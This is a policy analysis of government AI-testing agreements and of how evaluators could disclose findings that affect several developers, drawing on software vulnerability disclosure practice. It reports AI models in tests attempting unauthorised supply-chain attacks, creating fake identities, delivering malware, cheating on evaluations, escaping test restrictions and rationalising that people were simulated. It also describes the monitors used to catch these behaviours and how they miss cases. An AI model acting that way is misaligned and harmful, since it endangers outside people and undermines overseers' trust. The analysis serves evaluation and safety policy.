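The British government has been more open, publishing its MoUs with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in full. Each is short and mostly about economic growth, public services and scientific research, with a few lines on testing.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed on 13 February, has the least about confidentiality and publication. DSIT and Anthropic agreed to continue a research collaboration through the institute to "understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems" and to reduce those risks. The MoU contains no promise of access to any model, released or unreleased.

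DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed that July. The parties agreed to collaborate on understanding and reducing security risks, which "may include" a new "technical information sharing programme". They might also work to "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do. This is the closest any of the three comes to addressing who in government may see results. It favours wide circulation, but only as an aspiration, and it gives no official a right to see them.

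Google DeepMind made the firmest promise, in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published that December. The company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will also exchange more technical information about capabilities, signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and new security risks. The parties did not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, access before other governments, or a quick reply to requests. The memorandum lasts 36 months from the last signature, so until about the end of 2028. Its data clause covers privacy law and personal data, and no equivalent clause covers model secrets or test results.

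All three agreements are voluntary and not legally binding, so DSIT couldn't sue Google DeepMind for withholding a model, nor could the company sue DSIT under the MoU for publishing a result. None of them contains rules on ownership of results, confidentiality of findings, review before publication or disputes. The government made the Google DeepMind agreement on behalf of the Crown, so the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 probably didn't affect it, although its text doesn't cover such a move.

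The memoranda also don't appear to be the only agreements. Each states that it doesn't affect binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts on testing. The institute tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, more than seven months before OpenAI signed its MoU with DSIT, so something else must have governed that test. In March, the minister told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the "full details" of the agreements with the three companies were on the government's website. This was true of the MoUs, but the published details did not include the terms of testing.

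One of the other agreements is partly public. The AI Security Institute announced a research MoU with Google DeepMind on the same day that DSIT published its own memorandum with the company. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* described shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and work between the two teams. The company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), presented it as an agreement about foundational safety and security research. The initial research subjects include how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy.

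Joint publication suits that kind of work, but it would be a poor way to disclose a dangerous finding, because a joint paper normally needs every author's consent and any one of them can delay it. The institute described the research as building on its existing work testing Google DeepMind's models, so the research and the testing appear to be separate, though some of the same people are probably involved in both. A researcher who is writing a paper with a company's staff may find it awkward to publish a damaging result about that company, even if the contracts allow it.

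The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 1 April. Like the British memoranda, it has no legal effect and no terms on disclosing findings. It provides for "technical exchanges" with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, on capabilities and risks relevant to safety and national security. It doesn't promise access to unreleased models, though the parties may make separate arrangements.

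### What the UK institute has promised about its results

The institute's policy statements fill some of the gaps that the memoranda leave. In February 2024 it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. This is the closest the institute has come to issuing a general publication rule, and it leaves the institute a great deal of discretion, because "sensitive" could cover almost any serious finding. The policy also doesn't specify who decides that something is proprietary. If the developer decides, it has close to a veto over the parts of a report that would embarrass it most.

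Ministers have kept to much the same position. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, and that the institute aims to publish where possible. The question concerned models already on sale, for which discretion is less understandable than for unreleased products. The answer left the public unable to tell whether the institute had found nothing wrong with a particular model or had never seen it.

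The institute tells developers more than it tells the public, and in 2025 its contact with OpenAI went beyond formal reporting. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, the two teams met roughly once a week. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. This is a good way to fix one company's product, but findings can reach the developer piecemeal in conversation, without any formal notice. If the institute later finds the same weakness in another company's model, it may have trouble establishing what OpenAI knew and when, or giving the second developer equal treatment.

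The institute does not warrant that its feedback is accurate. This is useful for early warnings, because an evaluator that guaranteed its findings would have to wait until it was certain. Under the 2024 policy, the institute can tell a developer that something looks wrong after a few days of testing and correct itself later. The developer should check a preliminary result before withdrawing a product because of it.

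The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's findings as feeding into its daily work with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. A developer therefore has reason to expect that a British intelligence agency may learn what its model can do. The factsheet doesn't specify whether those partners receive full results, summaries or only general trends, or whether the developer is told who has received them.

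AISI's *Early lessons* describes a practice that could make it easier to agree on disclosure. Before the institute gets access to a model, it writes and approves its experiments and a draft of the report, including the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. It calls this preregistration, after the scientific practice of recording a study's plan in advance, and does it mainly to save time and maintain quality. The institute and the developer could also use the draft to agree what would happen after each kind of result. They might decide, for example, that the institute may publish a score on a standard test when the model is released, but must hold back a working attack until the developer has fixed the weakness. A developer would find it easier to agree to reasonable rules before it knew whether its model would pass.

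### The contract for NIST's research consortium

NIST has used a more formal kind of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), for research on AI safety. In November 2023 it invited organisations to join a consortium attached to the new US AI Safety Institute. Organisations applied by sending a letter of interest, and NIST asked those whose letters it accepted to sign a CRADA (Federal Register, 2023). NIST offered qualifying applicants a template, so members started from the same contract, whereas the testing MoUs are separate agreements with each company.

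A CRADA is a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside partners do research together. Unlike the British memoranda, it is based on a statute with specific rules about confidentiality. The strongest protection applies to trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a partner brings to the work. The laboratory may not disclose them, and this ban has no fixed end date.

Different rules apply to information that the joint research produces. The laboratory may, but need not, protect this information for up to five years if it would have been a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from the partner. Officials can release it sooner, and during that period they can also withhold it from requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

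Under these rules, CAISI could not reveal how a company had built its safeguard, but it might be free to reveal that the safeguard failed. In practice the two are often hard to separate, because explaining why an attack works usually means describing the safeguard it targets. Five years is also a long time in this field, given how quickly open models have been catching up with closed ones.

The consortium contract covers members' joint research with NIST, not pre-deployment tests. CAISI tests unreleased models under its agreements with individual developers. The consortium contract is still a useful precedent, because competing organisations accepted the same form of contract from a government body. A standard testing contract would make shared findings easier to handle, since every developer would have agreed to the same rules and would know that no competitor had better terms.

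### Testing without seeing the secrets

Some of these problems would shrink if evaluators saw less confidential material. In March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing on data that its owner doesn't want to hand over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) described research into evaluations where the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential for reasons such as intellectual property, data protection or national security.

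The work will use OpenMined's software, including a program called PySyft, which lets a data owner keep its data on its own server. An outside researcher writes code to analyse the data, often trying it on a made-up sample first, and submits it to the owner. If the owner approves, the server runs the code on the real data and sends back only the result. In an AI test, the developer could be the data owner, keeping its model and records on its own server and sending the evaluator scores. Hiding the evaluator's questions from the developer at the same time is harder. One way is to run the test inside a sealed part of a processor that neither side can inspect.

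This could help with shared findings. An evaluator that had found an attack on one company's model could run it against a second company's model and learn only whether it worked, not how the second company's safeguards operate. The second company would not see the attack. Few people would then know both companies' secrets.

Even with this approach, a score of "vulnerable" is itself sensitive, and somebody has to decide who may know it. The second company will want to see the attack as soon as it learns that its model failed. If the owner must approve each piece of code, a developer could refuse the tests it expects to fail. NIST's own examples of what the research might help measure, such as the effect of AI on workers' productivity, are fairly tame. CAISI hasn't announced that it will use the method in national-security tests of unreleased models.

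### The agreements compared

In the table, "not public" means that the text is unpublished, and "not covered" means that the published text has nothing on the point.

| Question | CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | UK with Anthropic | UK with OpenAI | UK with Google DeepMind | Australia with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text available? | Not public | Not public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
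| Legally binding? | Not public | Not public | No | No | No | No |
| Access before release? | Yes, for "major new models" (2024 terms) | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | "Priority technical access", timing not given | Not covered |
| Who owns the results? | Not public | Not public | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| What is confidential? | Not public | Not public | Not covered | Not covered | Personal data only | Not covered |
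| Who in government may see results? | Not public | Evaluators from across government may take part; the rest is not public | Not covered | A possible aim of deepening knowledge "across government" | Not covered | Not covered |
| May the developer review or delay publication? | Not public | Not public | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| What happens in a dispute? | Not public | Not public | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
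| What happens to a shared finding? | Not public | Not public | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the published memoranda covers a finding that affects more than one developer. The unpublished agreements and the UK institute's separate testing terms may do so. But a clause in one agreement would solve only part of the problem, because OpenAI, for example, can't give an evaluator permission to reveal Anthropic's secrets. The evaluator needs matching clauses in its agreements with every developer whose models it tests.

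## Judging how serious a finding is and whether it is shared

An evaluator that sends several companies a false alarm wastes their time and makes them slower to act on its next warning. If it waits until it is certain, it may leave people exposed to the danger for months. Before it tells anyone, it should check whether people are at risk now, whether the result repeats, whether the test set-up caused it, whether it occurs in the product people use, and whether different developers' models fail for the same reason.

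### Is anyone at risk now?

This check comes first because it determines how much time the evaluator has for the others. If a model may have sent malware to a stranger, the evaluator should send an emergency notice straight away. The notice needs only a few facts, such as what the model sent and how to remove it, and the evaluator can explain why the model did it later.

Most findings put nobody in immediate danger, so their seriousness depends on what the model attempted, how far it got and what stopped it. AISI noted that the worst attempts in the July 2026 incident failed because people were vigilant, not because of a reliable technical barrier. That makes those attempts more serious, since a volunteer who spots one malicious contribution may miss the next.

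Totals can hide these differences. Anthropic examined the eight Mythos 5 runs that involved unauthorised actions but not the main attack. According to XenoSpectrum, in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the test computer's password. It also published a fake payment page to distribute malware. Both actions count as unauthorised, but only the payment page could have harmed someone outside the test.

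### Does the result repeat?

AI models can respond differently each time they get the same task, so one alarming transcript shows that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is. AISI's *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing. Worrying results from quick automated tests lead to a round with more manual work, and worrying results from that round lead to intensive testing by experts. AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, partly because they don't mirror real use. It also didn't know how often a quick test would miss something that a slower one would catch. If a test misses the behaviour in a competitor's model, an evaluator could mistake a shared flaw for one company's problem.

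The institute used simulated challenges because repeating the July attack on the live internet would have been reckless. It ran them in Petri, a tool in which language models simulate everything the tested model interacts with. It tested GPT-6 Astra this way before the model's release, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Each challenge started with a summary of earlier failed attempts, because a similar summary had contributed to the July incident.

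The evaluator must also decide what counts as a repeat. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) counted a run as an attack if the model created a fake identity, influenced a human reviewer or delivered malicious code. A narrower definition can give a much lower rate. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same challenges on more models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs but created a fake identity in 27%. Both figures may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could handle. An evaluator should choose its definition before seeing the results, because changing it afterwards could make a finding look more or less widespread.

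Old transcripts can show whether a behaviour has happened before, if the search covers the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models getting into outside systems. After announcing these, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed some tests with internet access, and that those tests included a fourth case. It widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

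### Did the test cause it?

The misconfigured prompts in the July test put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 still tried to attack that network in seven of its ten runs with these prompts. (These are different from the ten runs in which agents acted on the live internet.) A developer could fairly object that the institute had given its model an impossible task.

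The best response is to correct the instructions and rerun the test, changing nothing else. If the behaviour disappears, the evaluator has mostly learned about its own test. If it continues, the evaluator can try changing the internet access or the wording of the goal. The institute already had part of the answer in July, because some agents with workable instructions had also left the simulated network.

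The cause may also lie with a contractor. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one evaluation partner. In those tests, the models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it. An evaluator that sees similar incidents in several companies' models should therefore check early who built the tests. If the same contractor built them all, its other customers may need a warning before the developers' competitors do.

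A faulty test doesn't fully excuse a model's bad behaviour, because ordinary users also write bad instructions and sometimes ask for the impossible. Developers may also argue that a model misbehaved only because it treated the test as a simulation, but models sometimes treat real work as a simulation too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that this happened in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated.

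### Does it occur in the product people use?

Järviniemi and colleagues switched off the filters against hacking in all their experiments, so Mythos 5's 60% rate of attempted attacks in their simulations is not an estimate of what customers would see. An evaluator would need to repeat the challenges with the filters on to estimate that. If the filters stopped the attacks, the developer would still want to know about the underlying tendency, but warning the public would be less urgent.

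"Product" should include more than the version on general sale. Developers offer some models with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and their own staff use models that nobody else can. AISI identified internal research and privileged access as settings where agents might cause harm. The check is simpler for a weakness in a safeguard, because the evaluator can try the attack on each developer's public product. Success on one product is no evidence about the others, because each company builds its own filters.

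### What the July run counts show

The July test shows how little a clean result can prove. Nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions were by Mythos 5, as Anthropic confirmed, and the tenth was by GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no unauthorised actions in their 44 runs. AISI's August post doesn't divide those runs by model, but an even split would give each about nine.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
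|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 7% |
| One of the five, if it had nine runs | 9 | 0 | 0% | Up to 28% |

A confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The calculation is easy when the count is zero. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it gets through *n* runs without misbehaving is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit in the table is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For 44 runs this is 6.6%, and for nine runs it is 28%. (The intervals for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are two-sided and use the exact binomial method.)

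The 7% limit applies to the average of the five models, so one model's rate could be much higher. A model as prone to this as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident, and one as prone as GPT-5.6 Sol would have a 77% chance. The July test therefore gave the institute almost no reason to think that the other five were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. To lower the upper limit for a single model to 1%, the institute would have needed about 300 runs of that model without an incident.

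In other tests by AISI, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI cautioned that this was not enough to conclude that models never would, because it had tested a limited number of scenarios and the models might have behaved better if they suspected a test.

The calculations above also assume that the runs were independent, but some agents reused what earlier ones had left online, including the credential used in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unauthorised actions. Runs that share a faulty prompt also tend to go wrong together.

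Linked runs contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so the true intervals are wider, by an amount that depends on how closely the runs were linked. If the linked runs contained only as much information as half as many independent runs, for example, the upper limit for the 44 runs would rise from 7% to 13%, and the limit for nine runs from 28% to 49%. Mythos 5's interval would become about 1.4 times as wide.

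Wider intervals don't correct for bias, though. If leftover accounts made it easier for later agents to misbehave, 21% may be too high for Mythos 5 in a clean environment. The other five models' rates might also be too low if those models ran before there were any leftover accounts to find. An evaluator can avoid both problems by isolating each run and removing whatever it leaves behind.

Even the gap between Mythos 5 (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) is less certain than it looks. If both models had the same true rate and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. Correlation between runs makes such a gap more likely by chance.

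The simulations were a much better test of whether the problem was shared. Järviniemi and colleagues ran each model 200 to 500 times, and the agents could not leave anything on the internet for each other. GPT-5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 500 runs. If the runs were independent, that would put the upper limit on its rate of attempts at 0.6%. The real limit is somewhat higher because the runs were five repeats of each of 100 scenarios, and it applies only to scenarios like these.

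### The cheating study

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the study that preceded the July alarm, provides a larger sample of a shared problem. The institute defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules. It gave five models hacking challenges in which they had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system, and did not prompt them to cheat.

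UK AISI used another language model to read the record of each run and flag cheating. It refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. The institute described the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor could still miss cases, although any remaining false alarms would push the rates up.

All five models cheated. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates and one raw count, 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each model had 475 runs. The other counts and the intervals in this table follow from those figures.

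| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 67 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60 | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 54 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 43 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 37 | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

These differences are too small to put the five models in a reliable order. After correcting for the ten pairwise comparisons, only one pair, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, clearly differs. But OpenAI's three models together cheated in 12.7% of their runs, and Anthropic's two in 8.4%. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in a thousand studies. These OpenAI models probably did cheat more often on these tasks.

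That still isn't a sound basis for ranking the companies, because the rate counts every kind of cheating equally. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet for answers, while the Anthropic models got round the restrictions on their test environment. Looking up an answer spoils a test, but attacking another system is potentially more serious because it could do damage outside the test.

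The monitor may also have missed more cheating by some models from both companies than by others, because it had less of their reasoning to check. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.7 often acted without writing any reasoning down.

The companies' ranking also depends on the test. In the institute's later simulations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted far more attacks than any OpenAI model. If an evaluator had announced in July that Anthropic's models behaved better, it would have had to explain the different result in August.

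The institute named all five models and showed their rates side by side. This was the right level of detail, because the next model from the same company may have a quite different rate. The institute did not name the model in its most alarming example, which ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The task was impossible because the institute had misconfigured it. Leaving out the name was fair to the developer, because one run of a broken test is no basis for comparing models.

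An evaluator checking whether a finding is shared needs to look at what each model did, because asking the models about cheating isn't enough. The models in the study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't help much either, since GPT-5.6 Sol's contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases.

### Do the models fail for the same reason?

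Two companies' models can behave alike because of a shared cause or for separate reasons. If the cause is shared, one warning may help every developer, and one company's fix may work for the rest. If the causes are separate, each developer needs its own report, and one company's fix reveals little about how to attack the others' models.

When the finding is a way past safeguards, the evaluator can try the same attack, unchanged, on each model. If it works on all of them, that suggests a common weakness. If each model needs its own version of the attack, the weaknesses may be separate even though the results look the same.

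Propensities are harder to explain. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at why models in their simulations didn't go through with an attack. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles, or expected to. This makes GPT-5.5's record of no attempted deliveries less reassuring, because the model might attack if it were easier.

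The researchers also asked models directly whether the maintainer in the July incident was a real person, and listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 favoured many of the same arguments but used them less often. All three are Anthropic models, so a shared feature of their training could plausibly explain the similarity.

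Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training encourages this motivated reasoning by favouring models that finish their tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they don't know how the companies trained the models. The cheating study is consistent with a training-based explanation, since more capable models did not cheat more often. Only the developers can examine their own training, so an evaluator would have to ask each of them separately. The evaluator shouldn't delay a warning while it waits for their answers. It can report that several models behave the same way and that it doesn't yet know why.

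### Choosing a first action

The table suggests a first action for common combinations of finding, urgency and spread. It is a proposal, not any evaluator's official policy. "Several" means that the evaluator has reproduced the finding in models from at least two developers. If the behaviour doesn't appear in a few test runs of a model, it is still unknown whether that model is affected. If a finding fits more than one row, the evaluator should start with the most urgent.

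| Kind of finding | Urgency | Spread | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | People outside the test may be at risk now | Any | Stop the test and warn those people |
| Incident | Contained, with nobody still exposed | One developer so far | Search other models' transcripts from the same test environment |
| Incident | Contained, with nobody still exposed | Several | Check whether the same contractor or set-up caused the incidents |
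| Safeguard weakness | Works on a product in use | One developer so far | Send the developer a working example, then try the attack on other products |
| Safeguard weakness | Works on products in use | Several | Confirm the attack on each product and prepare a private warning for every affected developer |
| Safeguard weakness | Works only on an unreleased model | Any | Tell the model's developer and retest before release |
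| Dangerous capability | Available now or soon | Any | Brief the government agency that would have to defend against it |
| Dangerous capability | Only in an unreleased model with safeguards off | Any | Retest with the safeguards on |
| Bad propensity | Seen in ordinary use | Any | Tell the developer and ask it to search its usage records |
| Bad propensity | Seen only in tests | One developer so far | Correct any faults in the test and repeat it, then run it on other developers' models |
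| Bad propensity | Seen only in tests | Several | Send each developer its own model's results and ask it to look for a cause in training |

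## How software vulnerability disclosure handles flaws in many vendors' products

Security researchers had a routine for reporting dangerous software flaws long before governments began testing AI models. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw privately tells the vendor that makes the product, then publishes the details once the vendor has fixed the flaw or an agreed period has run out. This works fairly well with one vendor but often goes wrong with many, and an AI evaluator who finds the same dangerous behaviour in several companies' models would face most of the same problems.

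### From report to publication

The finder sends the vendor a technical description, ideally with a working example of the attack. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several vendors' products, the finder can ask a coordinator to step in. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center's staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and then contact the vendor. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time.

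The vendor's engineers then reproduce the problem, work out which versions have it, and write and test a fix. Finally, the vendor and the finder publish details of the flaw, usually under a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that everyone can use to refer to it. Customers who run the software themselves need this notice because they may not install an update they don't know about.

Vendors sometimes dispute a finding. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre posts the vendor's statement even when it contradicts the centre's own assessment.

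### Why finders set deadlines

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose when to publish. Google Project Zero (2019) recalled that after more than a decade of this, many fixes still took over six months and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers were finding many of the same flaws. Project Zero instead gives each vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If not, it normally publishes when the 90 days are up.

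CERT/CC gives vendors 45 days before it discloses a flaw. It considers that deadline hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would speed up repairs. It also argues that if nobody discloses flaws responsibly, frustrated researchers will publish them to force vendors to act.

The table sets out both timetables, with Project Zero's taken from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

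| Situation | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw | Publishes 45 days after the first report, fixed or not | Gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix |
| Vendor releases a fix in time | Can negotiate a different date | Publishes details 30 days after the fix |
| Fix is nearly ready at the deadline | Can negotiate a different date | May allow 14 more days, and publishes by day 120 |
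| Attackers are already using the flaw | Will probably publish sooner | Gives the vendor 7 days, or 10 with a grace period |
| Fix requires a change to a standard | Allows longer | Has no special rule, but has made rare exceptions |

Vendors mostly meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, the team reported 1,927 flaws that it counted as new or fixed. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The other 60, about 3%, became public without a fix. Vendors may have achieved some of this speed by delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported, since the team acknowledges that vendors have put its reports ahead of reports with no deadline.

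Project Zero argues that publishing those few unfixed flaws does little harm, because its reports usually cover one part of an attack and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019. In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe quotes Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor, who warned that generative AI can quickly turn published demonstration code into a working attack.

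Willis (2025) also announced a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero reveals that it has done so. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the vendor, product, report date and disclosure deadline for each flaw, without technical details. One entry records a report to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The trial is meant to alert companies that build on the affected product and will have to pass on its fix. An AI evaluator could publish similar entries with little risk, because attackers already know that every leading model has weaknesses.

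### When many vendors have the same flaw

CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes two ways a flaw can end up in many vendors' products. The products may share a faulty component, in which case one vendor writes the fix and the others install it. Or the vendors may have made the same mistake separately, and each needs its own fix. CERT/CC considers separate mistakes rarer and harder to coordinate. In one case, it identified more than 23,000 Android apps with faulty encryption checks and had to deal with thousands of vendors.

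Most flaws shared by several companies' AI models will need a separate fix from each developer, because each trains its own models and builds its own filters. It helps that there are far fewer AI developers than app makers. CERT/CC regards flaws that need separate fixes from several vendors as a rare misfortune in software, but they may be normal in AI, given that the UK institute has found gaps in every leading model it has tested. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that protection varied between companies.

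FIRST, an international association of security response teams, gives the most detailed advice. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) recommends choosing one lead coordinator and giving vendors a reasonable embargo unless the flaw is already public. FIRST also warns that one vendor's fix can reveal the same flaw in a competitor's product, and that vendors may withhold information from each other for commercial advantage.

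The httpoxy weakness, which affected many web servers, shows how long a shared flaw can survive when nobody checks the other products. It was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered several times, but nobody investigated it widely until attackers used it in 2016. That investigation produced 14 CVE identifiers.

If an embargo involves too many people to stay secret, FIRST suggests a limited notice that names the product and the worst possible effect without hinting at how an attack would work. In April 2016 the makers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that fixes for serious flaws would arrive in five days, which gave system administrators time to prepare.

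CERT/CC has designed a protocol called Vultron to keep track of such cases. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* lists the six events that it follows:

- the vendor learns of the flaw;
- a fix is ready;
- somebody deploys the fix;
- the public learns of the flaw;
- somebody publishes a way to exploit it;
- somebody observes attacks.

Each event has either happened or not, which would give 2⁶ = 64 states if the events were independent. But a vendor can't prepare a fix for a flaw it doesn't know about, and nobody can deploy a fix that doesn't exist, so the three vendor events allow only four combinations. The three public events allow eight, which makes 4 × 8 = 32 states.

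With *n* vendors, each has its own four combinations but all share the same eight combinations of public events, so there are 4ⁿ × 8 states, or 8,192 for five vendors. Because the public events are shared, one vendor's announcement affects all the others. Each vendor controls the pace of its own fix, but it can't keep the flaw secret once another vendor has made it public.

Vultron therefore includes rules for embargoes. *Vultron Update* (2023) lists standard messages for proposing, accepting, revising and ending one. When participants want different lengths, CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends that they accept the earliest end date at once and treat the longer proposals as possible revisions. An embargo is then in place while they negotiate, and the vendor that wants the most time has to persuade the others to extend it.

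CERT/CC also stresses that participants can leave an embargo, so it isn't a non-disclosure agreement. A government evaluator may have less freedom. If its testing agreement makes a developer's information confidential, the evaluator could still be bound by that agreement after the embargo ends.

Embargoes often fail. In early notes for the FIRST guidelines, a working group of the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, judged a silent leak worse than a public one, because attackers have the flaw while vendors still believe it is secret, whereas everyone knows to act after a public leak (NTIA 2015). The group also described fast vendors waiting for the slowest because they feared exclusion from the next embargo.

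When a flaw becomes public early, CERT/CC advises everyone to drop the embargo and publish whatever advice they have. It doesn't recommend punishing leakers, but FIRST suggests that a sharing group could expel them. Expulsion would work poorly in AI because so few companies build frontier models that removing one would leave a large share of users unprotected.

Coordinators also disagree about whom to tell in advance. CERT/CC may give advance notice to unaffected vendors, outside experts, its sponsors and critical infrastructure sites at risk. Project Zero refuses requests for advance notice by default, because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about who is told. Three cases show the problems each approach can cause.

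### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws that let an attacker recover secrets, such as passwords, from the traces this left. Together they affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, and therefore most of the world's computers and phones.

Project Zero told the three companies about Spectre on 1 June 2017. Other research groups found the flaws independently. Google extended the normal deadline beyond 30 August, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018.

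The large technology companies that had to prepare fixes, including Microsoft and Amazon, knew about the flaws in advance. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2018 that Intel had also told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government. Intel told Congress it hadn't informed US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. CERT/CC, many smaller cloud companies and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system didn't know in advance either.

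The secret got out through work on the fixes. Programmers develop the Linux operating system in public, and observers noticed them rushing through a major change to how it protects memory. On 26 December an AMD engineer asked for AMD chips to be exempt from the change and explained which kind of attack they resisted. The Register published the story on 2 January. Google and Intel released details the next day, 216 days after the first report and six days before the agreed date.

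Because the coordinator, CERT/CC, was left out, it had no time to prepare and at first advised people to replace their processors. It then changed its advice to installing updates. Some fixes were faulty despite the long embargo, and on 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart.

An AI developer could give away a shared weakness in the same way, by boasting that its model resisted a particular kind of attack.

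### PHP, October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that news of the flaws leaked early and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

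Attackers may have known about the flaws before the public leak. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business saw attempts to exploit the flaws before they were disclosed, though it was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems. Somebody may have secretly leaked the details, or attackers may have found the flaws themselves. Syed and Khan caution that the evidence doesn't show attackers using AI.

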